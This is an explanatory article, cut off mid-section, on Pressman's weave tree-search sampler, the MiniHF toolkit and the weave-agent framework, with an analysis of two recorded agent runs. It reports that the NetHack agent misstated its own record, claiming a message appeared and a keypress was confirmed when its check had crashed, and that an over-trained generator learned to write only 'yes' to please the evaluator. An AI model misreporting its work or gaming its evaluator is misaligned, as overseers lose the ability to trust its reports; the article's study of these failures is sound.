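# John David Pressman's weave sampler and weave-agent framework

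## Where weave came from and the ideas it uses

Weave is a tree-search sampler for language models. It has a model write several continuations of a text, has an evaluator model score them, and extends the ones that score best. John David Pressman wrote it as part of MiniHF, an open-source toolkit for running, rating and fine-tuning language models on hardware the user controls. Weave-agent, a later program in the same repository, carries out tasks by using weave to write Python code one block at a time, running the code, and then checking the result.

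Pressman publishes code on GitHub under the name JD-P. Besides MiniHF, the account hosts Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of AI-generated images with their prompts and aesthetic ratings. It also has the Discord bot that gathered the ratings and some training code for image generators. Pressman also created RetroInstruct, a royalty-free dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions. Weights & Biases sells an unrelated product, also called Weave, for monitoring AI agents.

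### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe the loop that generates text from these probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the result back into the model for the next draw.

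The model's raw output is a list of numbers called logits, one for each token. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to about 87%, so a lower temperature gives more predictable text. A program can also read the probabilities without drawing a token. Weave's evaluator does this with a yes/no question about a text, turning the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a score.

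Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt gives different text on different runs. The loop also never revises a token after appending it, so a poor token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. A weak model can spoil a long passage with one early mistake.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token over a very large body of text, so it continues whatever document it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a list. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good replies, after which it usually answers. The part of MiniHF that writes text can start from a base model such as GPT-J or NeoX, while Pressman recommends an instruction-tuned model for the part that judges it.

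A reward model scores a text instead of continuing it as an ordinary language model does. The online tutorial *rlhf intro* writes this score as r(x), which measures how desirable the string x is. Developers mostly use reward models in training, to adjust a language model so that its output earns higher rewards while the model keeps the knowledge it started with. Weave uses the score during generation, to choose between half-finished texts.

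Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total, 1/256 as many. Several adapters can share one base model, and MiniHF relies on this to generate text with one adapter and evaluate it with another.

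### Loom and the labor of choosing

Each run of the sampling loop can come out differently, so a user can keep several results and continue each of them several times, which turns the text into a tree. Reynolds and McDonell call this tree a multiverse, after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and they built a writing tool around it using OpenAI's GPT-3. Such tools are now called looms. *OpenLoom*, a proposed standard for them, traces the idea to their 2021 paper. A forum post titled *link to language models are multiverse generators* connects the original Loom with an essay by Janus, a writer on language models whose ideas Pressman cites in the code of both MiniHF and weave-agent.

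In the public version, which socketteer maintains as *loom*, the user picks a point in the text and asks for some number of continuations. The user reads them, continues from the best one, and can edit, delete or merge branches. Rejected branches stay in the file, so the user can return to an earlier fork.

Reynolds and McDonell propose adaptive branching to decide where a text should fork. The method samples distinct tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, so it creates one branch when the model is confident and many when it is uncertain. They point out that forcing a branch where the model puts more than 99% of its probability on one token only produces incoherent text, while branching where the probability is spread over many tokens produces interesting continuations.

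Five people tested the tool over several months and, with GPT-3, wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. This is weak evidence about the quality of the writing, because there were only five testers and the tool's own designers reported the results. The more useful observation for weave is that some interface designs let a person get coherent and interesting passages out of GPT-3 just by choosing among its outputs.

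In the *MiniHF* README, Pressman argues that models small enough to run locally usually fall short of what a user will accept. But because their output is random, even a weak model sometimes gets a passage right, and a user can keep sampling until it does. In an idealized case where one passage in ten is acceptable and the draws are independent, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one acceptable passage is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

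However, someone has to read the 16 passages, and then 16 more for the next stretch of text. Without pruning, the tree soon becomes unmanageable, because four continuations at each of five steps make 1,024 endings. Pressman calls this a heavy cognitive burden for the user and an even bigger problem for the interface designer, because managing branches does not come naturally to people. Pressman proposes distilling the user's judgment into a reward model and letting a search program choose the passages, and expects that users will always want this.

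"Always" is too strong, because Reynolds and McDonell had found almost the opposite worry among writers. When their interface made it easy to generate text and hard to change it, users became passive, and design flaws could damage their feeling that the work was theirs. The two then developed features to get users involved again, such as easier editing and notes kept outside the tree. Choosing is much of the point of writing a novel, so Pressman's case is better for work in which nobody cares about authorship, such as producing thousands of training examples or getting a program to run. Weave was later used for both.

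The case also depends on how well the judge recognizes good passages. The 81% in the example is the chance that the batch contains a good passage, which a person who knows what they want will generally find. A reward model that cannot tell good passages from bad ones picks at random, so the chance of getting a good one falls back to 10%. Automating Loom therefore shifts the difficulty from generating good text to recognizing it.

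Other researchers were reaching similar designs at about the same time. Pressman writes that weave converges toward the method in *Tree of Thoughts* by Yao and colleagues, and that MiniHF's developers had not read that paper when they designed weave. The approach has since become standard. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets* (2026) cites a series of tree-search decoding methods from 2024 and 2025, in which a program branches into several candidate continuations and expands the most promising. MiniHF differs from these methods more in why Pressman built the search than in how the search works.

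### Inventing the document

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Pressman advised prompt writers that "your prompt needs to be so big it's its own finetune". MiniHF is an attempt to apply that advice literally, by turning a prompt into an actual finetune.

A base model has learned to predict documents, so a prompt works by looking like the beginning of a document in which the wanted text comes next. A person who wants a recipe can write the top of a cookbook page. Most prompting uses kinds of document that already exist, and the user has to guess which of them the model knows well. Pressman proposes asking more broadly what document *could* exist that would contain the answer. The document's stated origin need not be true. A user can make up the inputs and outputs of software that nobody has written, or the autobiography of someone who never lived, and the model will continue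 in the same manner if it can predict the pattern.

A prompt may use an invented format so unlike anything in the training data that the model soon stops following it. With MiniHF, the user can write examples of the format and train the model on them, so the format is no longer new to it. Pressman describes this as the reverse of usual prompting, in which people have to think in terms the model has already learned.

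Pressman backs the idea with a theory of how these models learn. In this theory, a network picks up simple correlations between words early in training. Later, learning what the text means becomes a more efficient way to predict difficult text than relying on those correlations. Pressman dismisses as absurd the rival view that ChatGPT is a "stochastic parrot" rearranging phrases. Whether or not Pressman is right, MiniHF relies on only two facts: language models can often continue an unfamiliar kind of document after a few examples, and training on more examples makes them better at it.

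Weave-agent applies the same idea to action. Pressman (2024) explains, in comments at the top of a published run, that the agent's whole history is written as one long Python file, to which the model keeps adding the next block. No training set contained a file like this, but training sets did contain enormous numbers of Python files and of programs that call other programs, which is the pattern weave-agent uses to divide up a task.

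### The parts of MiniHF

Pressman describes a three-step routine that uses every part of the MiniHF toolkit. Users first try out the new kind of document as a prompt, then train a reward model on their feedback, and finally train the writing model itself.

The web interface covers the first step. Much as in Loom, the user splits a session into several chains of completions and keeps the best. The user can add these choices and the resulting texts to a dataset and export it as a file of conversations.

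A tuning script makes the generator adapter, the LoRA that writes text, from that file or from plain text files the user wrote by hand. Pressman suggests writing the first drafts by hand, because working with a model that has not yet adapted to the user's style or format is slow. A model tuned on a small dataset can overfit, which means it memorizes the examples and loses its general ability. The script therefore mixes in general text from RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus, when the user supplies less than about 10 megabytes.

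The evaluator adapter is the LoRA used to judge text, and Pressman's design uses this same reward model in two ways. During training, it can rank a large body of text by similarity to the intended kind of document, so that a few pages from the user are enough to find many related ones. During writing, it is used to choose between weave's branches. This doesn't require retraining the generator, so a user who changes the evaluator sees the effect immediately.

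The evaluator also departs from the argument for the toolkit. The first usable versions of MiniHF learned from the user's ratings by training a small scoring layer attached to Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. It took many ratings before the scores could usefully steer the generator. Pressman then switched to asking a general instruction-tuned model a written yes/no question about each text, which requires no ratings. According to the README, the evaluator script trains on bulk pretraining data, and support for the user's own data is planned. For now, then, the search automates only the judgment that the user can express in the wording of a question. Writing a question takes far less work than rating hundreds of samples, but it loses the preferences that people can act on and struggle to state. Loom captured those preferences each time a person picked a branch.

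Another script uses the evaluator's verdicts to train the generator directly, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Because the two have separate adapters, the evaluator can stay frozen while the generator changes.

### Chronology

- **2023.** Pressman releases MiniHF, with weave as its search-based sampler.
- **May 2024.** Pressman, in *Weave Agent Specification*, last active on May 25, sketches an agent that pairs each planned action with an expected observation and a set of questions for checking whether the action worked.
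- **July 2024.** Pressman publishes a guide to making synthetic text data, dated July 13, for the RetroInstruct project. The README of *RetroInstruct* lists weave's tree search among the ways to produce such data.
- **December 2024.** On December 23 Pressman posts the record of a weave-agent run in which the task is to beat a simple program at tic-tac-toe. By then the single agent of earlier versions has become a tree of subagents, each with its own part of the task.
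- **January 2025.** Pressman (2025), in *Prompt For Mistral-large To Create A Weave-Agent Bootstrap File*, posts a prompt for having another language model write the file that sets up a weave-agent task. It contains a guide to such files dated December 31, 2024, in which Pressman warns that the format has changed a great deal as the framework evolved.
- **April 2026.** The MiniHF repository holds 236 commits (saved sets of changes) and still has no packaged release, so anyone who wants weave runs it from the source code.

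## How the weave sampler generates and scores text

Weave automates what a Loom user does by hand. Pressman explains the purpose of each part of weave in the MiniHF README, and the weave-agent program contains the settings for each search. The search function, weave_tree_search, is in a separate file, weave.py. The README and the agent program cover most of its steps, but neither gives the exact rule for choosing a branch.

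### One search, step by step

A search starts from a prompt. In MiniHF the user writes the prompt, and in weave-agent it consists of the recent part of the agent's record and a hint about the kind of block to write. The generator writes a batch of short continuations, and the evaluator scores each one in the context of the prompt. The search uses these scores to choose which branch to extend with a new batch.

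Pressman goes beyond a simple tree search because an evaluator can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot score a long document as a whole. Weave can estimate the value of a long branch from partial scores, for instance by averaging them, and pass the estimate back to earlier forks. According to Pressman, this lets weave assemble text of any length.

The search has a fixed budget, and weave-agent uses the result as the next block of its record. The README and the agent program don't specify whether a high enough score can end a search early. They also don't specify whether weave returns the best-scoring branch from the whole search or the last one it selected.

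An invented example shows why it helps to pass scores back. The task is to write a story that turns into a wedding party. Weave generates three openings, scores each from 0 to 1, and writes two continuations for each of the two highest-scoring openings.

| Opening | Score alone | Scores after one more step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a couple arrives at a church | 0.80 | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.60 |
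| B: a baker takes an order for a huge cake | 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C: a man repairs a boat | 0.20 | none | none |

On the first scores alone, weave would choose A, but the couple in A turn out to have come for a funeral. After one more step, B has the higher average, so weave returns B and the continuation that scored 0.90, two of the seven passages it generated. C might have been the best opening if the man was repairing the boat for a wedding, but the search dropped it before the story could reveal that.

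Averaging can also favor the wrong branch, because weave needs only one good continuation. A branch whose continuations score 0.95 and 0.15 averages 0.55, so it loses to a branch where both score 0.60, even though it has the highest-scoring continuation.

### The logit evaluator

Weave's scores come from a logit evaluator, a language model that answers a yes/no question about the text. Under the example prompt in the MiniHF README, the model must answer only yes or no, and must answer no if the text is not a story or if it suspects a trick. The user's prompt and the response then appear between labelled markers, followed by the question of whether the text "is becoming or has become a wedding party".

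The words "is becoming" help the search by letting a half-finished story score higher if it is moving toward a wedding party. If the question covered only finished wedding parties, nearly every early branch would score low, and the search would have little basis for choosing between them.

In the README of RetroInstruct, Pressman describes the score as the relative log odds of the "yes" and "no" tokens, which is the difference between their logits:

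s = z_yes − z_no = log(p_yes / p_no)

The two forms are equal at a temperature of 1, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. A score of 0 means the model is undecided, and a positive score means it leans towards yes. When weave-agent checks its own work, Pressman's program converts this into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no)

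If the logits are 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", then s is 2 and the converted score is about 0.88. Log odds are far more useful to a search than a written answer, because they can rank sixteen candidates even if all of them would get a plain "yes".

The formula ignores every token except the two answers. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 2% and "no" 1%, the score is 0.67, although the model had a 97% chance of writing something else. The instruction to answer only yes or no reduces this problem by moving probability onto those two tokens.

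A user often cares about more than one quality. For that, Pressman writes a constitution, a list of principles that each have a yes/no question, an expected answer and a weight. The sample constitution is for a character called Hermes. One question, with a weight of 1.0, is about whether Hermes is scholarly, and another, with a weight of 0.7, is about whether Hermes keeps unruly subagents under control. The README gives the weights but no formula for combining the answers. The natural choice is a weighted sum:

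S = Σ w_i a_i s_i

Here w_i is the weight of question i, s_i is its log odds, and a_i is 1 if the expected answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A response that scores 2 for scholarship and −1 for control would get 2 − 0.7 = 1.3.

Pressman also recommends breaking a vague question such as "Is this writing good?" into specific ones, as teachers do with a grading rubric. Weave-agent has a separate file of questions for each type of block. Adding log odds treats each answer as independent evidence, so two equally weighted answers of 80% yes combine to 94%. Questions from one vague question will probably overlap, and then the sum counts some evidence twice.

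### From reward heads to written questions

MiniHF originally scored text with a reward head, a layer trained on users' ratings. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers that Pythia-1b produced to represent the text's content. The simplest such head computes the score r = w · h + b, where h is the embedding and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The head learns preferences only from ratings, so a new kind of document needs new ratings.

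With a prompted evaluator, changing the goal from a wedding to a funeral takes one edit. Pressman argues that this approach needs fewer ratings, makes switching tasks easier and gives better results, because a language model already contains an implicit model of human values. The first two advantages follow from the design. Supporting the third would require a comparison of the two kinds of evaluator on the same texts, which the README doesn't include.

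MiniHF's evaluators don't need training in literary judgment. *minihf_evaluator_mistral_7b_v0.1* is a LoRA for the language model Mistral 7B, tuned on general instruction data, and its model card gives "Does 2 + 2 = 4?" as an example of a correct prompt. Its score for a story therefore depends on how well a general question-answering model understands stories.

### The search settings and what they cost

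Weave-agent uses the same search settings for most blocks but runs a larger search for its reasoning blocks, where it decides what to do next. Pressman doesn't explain the settings in the program, so the last column of this table is inferred from their names and from how other tree searches use the same terms.

| Setting | Most blocks | Reasoning blocks | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 256 | 256 | Maximum length of one continuation |
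| Budget | 72 | 288 | Continuations in the whole search |
| Round budget | 24 | 96 | Continuations before the search commits to a branch |
| Expansion | 16 | 32 | Continuations added to a branch at a time |
| Beam width | 1 | 1 | Branches kept after each round |
| Lookahead | 3 | 3 | Steps the search may explore beyond the text it has committed to |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.2 | Randomness, either in the text or in the choice of branch |

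Both groups allow three rounds, since 72 is three times 24 and 288 is three times 96.

A reasoning block takes at most 288 × 256 = 73,728 generated tokens if the budget counts continuations, or about 2.36 million if it counts expansions, each of which adds 32 continuations. The timestamps in Pressman's December 2024 record suggest that it counts continuations. The first reasoning block appears 54.5 seconds after the entry before it. Generating 73,728 tokens in that time would take about 1,350 tokens a second, which is plausible for a server that handles many requests together. If the budget counted expansions, the server would need to generate up to 43,000 a second.

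Most other blocks would then take at most 72 × 256 = 18,432 tokens. If a finished block is three continuations long, or 768 tokens, weave generates up to 24 tokens for each one it keeps, and up to 96 for a reasoning block of the same length. The evaluator must also read every candidate once for each question, though it predicts only one token each time.

The temperature is harder to interpret, but it makes more sense as a control on the choice of branch than on the generator. A low value would then mean that weave usually takes the best-scoring branch but sometimes tries another. If the temperature applied to the generator, a value of 0.2 would give the first token in the earlier three-token example more than 99% of the probability. Sixteen continuations would often be nearly identical, so there would be little reason to generate that many.

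### Whether weave is Monte Carlo tree search

Pressman calls weave a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods behind the strongest Go programs. Standard MCTS repeats four steps. It selects a promising position in the tree, adds a new move there, plays the game out to estimate the result, and passes that result back up the tree. To select a branch, it commonly takes the one with the highest value of

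Q_i + c √(ln N / n_i)

where Q_i is the average result of branch i, n_i is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches with few visits, so the search comes back to them even after a poor start.

Like Monte Carlo tree search, Weave builds a tree and passes scores back. It has no separate setting for c, and nothing in its settings suggests that it uses playouts, which would mean writing a text to the end before scoring it. It can still count as Monte Carlo tree search without them, since AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also replaced playouts with a learned estimate of who was winning.

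The beam width is a bigger difference. The online guide *Tree Search and MCTS* classifies search methods partly by how they pick the next node. Standard MCTS uses the formula above and can return to any branch, while beam search keeps a fixed number of top candidates and discards the rest. Weave-agent's searches have a beam width of 1 and a limit on each round, so they appear closer to beam search with some lookahead than to standard MCTS.

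### Tree of Thoughts and more recent searches

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) divides this kind of search into four parts: a way to propose the next step, a way to evaluate partial solutions, a test for whether the goal has been reached, and a strategy for exploring the tree. Weave and Tree of Thoughts propose and evaluate steps in much the same way, since in both a language model writes the candidates and a language model judges them.

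Tree of Thoughts usually divides text into meaningful steps, such as one equation in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Weave divides it by token count, so its evaluator may have to score half a sentence. The Game of 24 also has an exact goal test, because anyone can check whether an equation equals 24. No such test exists for a good story or sound reasoning, so weave has to rely on its scores and its budget.

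For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues kept the five best partial solutions at each step, and for crosswords they used a search that could backtrack. Weave-agent keeps only one branch, so a wrong choice at the end of a round probably stays in the block.

The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides searches of this kind into methods based on MCTS and other guided searches, and treats reward design as central to both. A larger search doesn't always give better answers. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a search modelled on AlphaZero on the Game of 24 and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and found that accuracy fell as the search budget grew. They fixed this by adding random noise when choosing which candidates to consider, and by spending the budget in rounds, dropping the weaker half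 of the candidates each time. Weave also works in rounds, but it cuts far more, keeping one branch out of as many as 24 continuations.

The other common complaint is that tree search takes too much computation. *LiteSearch*, a 2025 search method for math problems, is a response to tree searches that often need more than ten times the computation of ordinary generation. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the generator's probabilities to guide the search, so it doesn't need a separate evaluator. That would not work well for weave, because a passage can be very probable without bringing the story any closer to a wedding.

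*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets* criticizes searches that keep the same settings regardless of how much of the token budget is left, because they may branch too much near the end or stop too early. Weave-agent appears to have this weakness because its settings are fixed.

Search works best with a reliable score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Brenner, 2026) presents a system that combines a language model with MCTS to improve scientific programs. The system scores each program by its measured performance on a task, and this score is much harder to game than one from a model answering a question about prose.

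### How the search goes wrong

Weave can lose a good opening very early. If the round budget counts continuations, a round of 24 has room for one batch of 16 openings and 8 continuations of a single opening. The other 15 openings are judged only on their first 256 tokens. A reasoning round has 32 openings and two further batches, but at least 30 of the openings still get no continuation. This favors passages that look good immediately over those that take time to develop, such as an argument that begins by examining an objection.

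A larger budget reduces that risk but makes the search more likely to encounter a bad passage that the evaluator scores too highly. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 200 passages is bad but gets the top score. A batch of 16 would contain such a passage about 8% of the time, a search of 72 about 30% of the time, and a search of 288 about 76% of the time. Because the search picks high scores, it will tend to return that passage. The extra computation that weave-agent uses on its reasoning blocks therefore helps only if the evaluator very rarely makes this mistake.

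MiniHF's evaluator has such a weakness. Pressman reports that when MiniHF trains a generator on the yes/no scores for too long, the generator ends up writing only "yes". Training optimizes against the evaluator's scores far more than one search does, but both favor whatever the evaluator scores highly. Asking more questions would help if a passage that wrongly scores well on one question scores poorly on another. That is less likely when the same model answers every question, because the word "yes" in a passage may push all the answers in the same direction.

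## How weave-agent works, and what two recorded runs show

Weave only chooses between pieces of text, while an agent also has to decide what to do, do it, and find out whether it worked. Pressman's agent designs went from a planner to a task board to a tree of subagents.

### The planner of May 2024

Pressman's May 2024 specification describes an agent that writes its whole plan before carrying out any of it. The plan is a stack of items, each with an expectation (what the agent should observe afterwards), an action, and a list of yes/no questions for checking the result. In Pressman's example, the goal is to make a royalty-free dataset for teaching language models to draw ASCII art. The goal item has no action, only an expectation and nine questions, such as whether a file called `train.json` contains ASCII art.

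The planner then works in a loop. A model reads the stack and estimates whether the goal's questions would have the expected answers if the agent followed the plan. The estimate combines yes/no probabilities using a rule such as Bayes' theorem. If the model expects the plan to fail, it diagnoses what is missing and adds or changes an item. For instance, if the stack is empty, it adds a step that creates a project directory. The loop ends when the model expects the plan to succeed. The agent then carries out the plan, asks each item's questions about the real results, and goes back to planning if an expectation fails.

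Pressman's reason for writing expectations down is that neural networks seem to be better at judging whether two things are the same than at noticing problems unprompted. Asking whether the expected thing happened should therefore help.

The weak point is the planning loop, because an overconfident model will approve a bad plan, and nothing outside the model checks the plan until the agent acts. In the example, eight of the nine questions should get a yes and the one about exceeding a $1,000 budget should get a no, but the format has no place to record the difference.

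### From a task board to subagents

Before the current design, weave-agent wrote a single chain of blocks and tracked its work on a task board, with a card for each part of the job. Pressman does not explain why the board replaced the planner, but comments in the December 2024 code describe the board's faults. According to Pressman, the model did not update the board unless prompted, so the program needed a separate stage for updates before the action. This stage had no fixed structure, and the agent could get stuck there, repeatedly trying to settle the same task.

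The agent also tended to declare tasks finished too early. Pressman required it to pass tests before closing a card, but this limited its ability to set its own tasks. When it hit a dead end, returning to the larger task was clumsy and manual.

The idea for the replacement came from a failed action. The agent had tried to write a program with subroutines, run out of space, and relied on subroutines that did not exist. Pressman thought using subroutines looked like a good strategy and that the framework should support it.

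In the new design, a task works like a function call. A parent agent creates a subagent with a description of the task, a time budget and a schema, which is the required form of the answer. For tic-tac-toe, the schema is one true/false value called "victory". The subagent works until it returns an answer or runs out of time, and the framework checks the answer against the schema. Subagents can create more subagents until each task takes only a few actions. Programmers divide problems in the same way, so Pressman expects any model trained on code to plan this way easily. The drawback is that an agent can no longer change its goal in the middle of a task.

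The two recorded runs provide little evidence about this design, because in both the main agent tries to do everything itself. The published code for returning an answer would crash because it uses an undefined variable, `schema`.

### Why everything is Python

Every action is a program in the long Python file that holds the agent's history. Many other agents act through tool calls, which are short structured requests to a fixed set of functions. Pressman prefers programs for three reasons. A program can combine many small steps into one coherent action, so the model doesn't get stuck on details. Training data also contains far more code than examples of any particular tool interface. Finally, almost any task that involves text already has a Python library.

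The file format is also meant to keep the model on task, since a language model reading a web page or a game screen may start continuing that text instead. The Python file shows the page or screen as one labelled block among many, a cue that the model's point of view is outside the text it is reading. Pressman calls this a "diegetic interface", Janus's term for an interface that belongs to the world of the text.

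### One tick

Weave writes each of the model's blocks with the search settings described earlier. One tick goes as follows:

1. The framework adds a reminder that lists each subagent's task, test results and remaining time. It then adds the current observations, such as the game board.
2. The model writes an orientation block, which is a discussion between several named viewpoints. One proposes hypotheses, for example, and another compares them with the observations. The framework does not run this block.
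3. The model writes an action program, and the framework runs it at once. If the program crashes, the model sees the error and tries again, with three attempts in total. After three failures the tick ends.
4. The model writes an expectation, describing what success and failure would look like.
5. The model can add or remove observations for the next tick.
6. The model writes an evaluation program to test whether the action worked.
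7. The framework runs this test along with the task's permanent tests, and records the results in an outcome block.

The model therefore writes its expectation after the action has run. It usually has not seen the result, but an error message from the action can reveal it.

The evaluation can be an ordinary code test, which suits exact questions such as whether a certain square on the board contains an X. It can also be a logit evaluator, which suits matters of judgment such as whether a piece of writing flows well. Both return a value between 0 and 1. The agent wrote all its tic-tac-toe tests as ordinary code, which makes sense for a game. The model can still make mistakes in these tests.

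The model sees the latest 60 blocks, plus the first two, which contain the framework's source code and the setup file for the task. The agent can find older blocks by writing a search query. An index ranks past blocks with BM25, a standard formula that favors documents containing the query's rarer words. In the December version, the agent wrote many queries for blocks tagged "tictactoe", but the framework had tagged every block "placeholder". By January Pressman had replaced the tags with descriptions written by the model.

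### The tic-tac-toe run

In the run of December 23, 2024, the task was to beat a basic computer opponent. The setup file took the center square for the agent, and the opponent replied in the top left corner. The agent then won in four ticks and about 22 minutes.

| Tick | Action programs written | Agent's move | Opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | none |
| 2 | 2 | bottom right | top middle |
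| 3 | 3 | top right | middle left |
| 4 | 3 | bottom left, winning | none |

Only 3 of the 11 action programs ran to the end. Six of the eight failures came from one wrong variable name. Inside an action function the agent's name is `subagent`, but the line that registers the function must use `self`. The framework's hint gave a third name, `agent`, which would also have failed. Weave-agent checks each program's syntax before accepting it, but an undefined name only raises an error when Python runs the line.

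One of the six programs had nothing to do with the game. It tried to count the letters in a ciphertext from `cipher.txt`. The trace does not show where the program came from. It may have come from the index of past blocks, which the framework keeps on disk and does not clear between runs.

All three programs that worked picked a free corner at random. In the third tick, the opponent was one move from completing the top row. Two corners were free, and the program happened to pick the one that blocked the row. By the fourth tick, only the bottom left corner was free. Taking it completed a diagonal for the agent and blocked the opponent's left column.

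The agent had mentioned neither the win nor the threat in its reasoning, and had described the opponent's last move as not immediately threatening. The first program it wrote in that tick crashed because of the wrong variable name before it could try to play in the top left corner, which the opponent already held.

The opponent's three replies fit a simple rule of taking the first empty square, counting from the top left. Against that rule, a player who holds the center and then picks corners at random wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Starting with the top right corner always wins, while starting with either of the other two open corners wins only if the next pick is the top right. The victory is therefore weak evidence that the agent can plan, though it shows that the agent could recover from errors and get a working program to run.

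The checks gave mixed results. In the second tick, the evaluation program crashed, so there was no outcome block, and the agent wrongly concluded that its corner move had failed. The test in the third tick correctly checked the square the agent had just taken. In the fourth tick, the server no longer returned a board, probably because the game was over, so the same kind of test gave the winning move a score of 0. The task's permanent test, which came from the setup file, correctly reported the win.

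### The NetHack run

Pressman published another trace on January 19 as *Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025). NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game that uses text characters as graphics. The task was to beat the game, with a time limit of six hours.

The agent's first four action programs all failed. Two of them tried to register functions that the agent had never defined. The other two called a method that did not exist, which the setup file had wrongly given as the way to send keys. The agent eventually got past the introduction and reached this room:

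```
-+-+--
|....+
|..f.|
|$F%@-
------
```

The @ is the player's character. A wall is directly below it, and the dash to its right is an open door. The agent decided to press "j", which moves the character down.

For most of the run, however, the agent did not press the key. Its programs first checked that the screen showed the right dungeon level and character name, but this check always failed. Early versions looked for a whole line that exactly matched the text. Later ones looked for the character's name followed directly by a bracket, but the screen had a space in between. Eleven programs stopped at this check without sending anything.

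The agent blamed the delay after the keypress and raised it from one second to two, then three, and eventually ten. After the six-second attempt, it wrote that the wait was not the main problem, but then planned to wait seven seconds. The last four of the eleven programs recorded the check's failure as an error, but the agent never mentioned this in its reasoning.

The agent finally tried "l", which moves right, in a program without the check. The character moved into the doorway, with an open corridor ahead. But the agent's test looked for the message "You move.", which never appeared on the screen, so the test reported failure. The agent noticed that the map had changed, but it decided that the "j" key must have a special problem and went back to testing it. There was again a wall below the character, and this wall, the one in Pressman's title, was now the obstacle for the first time.

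The agent considered slow processing, a bug in the key-sending tool and a hidden prompt as explanations, but never the wall. It also began to misstate its own record. It claimed that "You move." had appeared, and later that it had confirmed the "j" in the terminal's buffer, although the program meant to check the buffer had crashed.

The run supports part of Pressman's argument for expectations. The agent noticed in tick after tick that the character had not moved as expected. It could not work out why, and comparing an expectation with a result does not explain a mismatch.

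### What the evaluator scored highly

After most blocks the model writes, the traces show a yes/no question with an answer and a percentage, such as "No. (79.679%)". The traces do not define the percentage, but it is probably the probability of the printed answer, with the answer drawn at random. Some answers have percentages well below 50%, which would not happen if the program always printed the likelier answer. The percentage is also unlikely to be the probability of "yes" in every case, because three of the four action programs in the NetHack trace that tried to register a function they had never defined got "No" with 90% or more.

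On this reading, "No. (79.679%)" means a 20% chance of "yes". The first three action programs in the tic-tac-toe run were identical, but the evaluator gave them 20%, 64% and 52% chances of "yes". The record it was given presumably changed each time to include the earlier failures, yet it scored the program higher after it had crashed than before.

The scores were also not higher for the programs that worked. The three that ran averaged 37%, while the eight that failed averaged 51%. The winning program got 23%, less than the ciphertext program's 35%. Eleven programs are too few to establish a pattern, but the wording of the question may explain the scores. The question is whether the program delegates properly or takes a step towards solving the problem, and whether it saves its progress in files and external programs. It does not cover whether the code will run, and a tic-tac-toe move does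 not need files.

The reasoning scores in the NetHack run are more worrying, because weave-agent uses its largest searches on the orientation blocks, where it reasons about the problem. Each score is the probability that the evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the block showed high-quality reasoning and identified the essential features of the problem. After the first failed attempt to move, the agent wrote 15 orientation blocks, which scored between 77% and 96%. A plan to wait four seconds instead of three scored highest, while the plan to try a different key scored lowest, even though it was the only one that moved the character. Its score was only one percentage point below the next lowest, but the evaluator clearly could not tell a repetitive misdiagnosis from a useful experiment. A larger search with the same evaluator would probably produce more polished versions of the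 same mistake.

### Evidence from a measured agent

Both traces are single runs with no baseline. They show how weave-agent can fail, but not how often it fails or whether weave's search helps. Finding out would require running the same model on the same tasks many times, with and without the search. A stronger model would probably make fewer coding errors either way, so a better result alone would not show that the search helped.

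Antoniades, Örwall, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *SWE-Search*, which adds Monte Carlo tree search to an agent that fixes software bugs. They tested it with five language models on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. On average, it solved 23% more problems than similar agents without the search, or about 25 for every 20 they solved. SWE-Search can also return to an earlier state of the code and try a different series of actions, whereas weave-agent searches over the text of one block, runs it, and continues from the result. The gain therefore suggests that search can help agents, but it is little evidence of how well weave-agent's version works.

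Weave-agent itself is still experimental, and its two traces contain no success rate to set beside SWE-Search's.

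## Training models on the output, and Pressman's safety argument

Weave and weave-agent use a lot of computation to produce better text than the model would write in one attempt, but they don't improve the model itself. Pressman proposes filtering out the failures and training the model on the rest. If this works, the model can write such text without the search, and the next round of generation and training starts from a better model.

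### From RLAIF to synthetic data

MiniHF's first version of this cycle was RLAIF. The program takes a prompt from a stored set, and the generator continues it for 128 to 256 tokens. The evaluator answers the constitution's yes/no questions about the continuation, and the program adjusts the generator so that its text scores higher.

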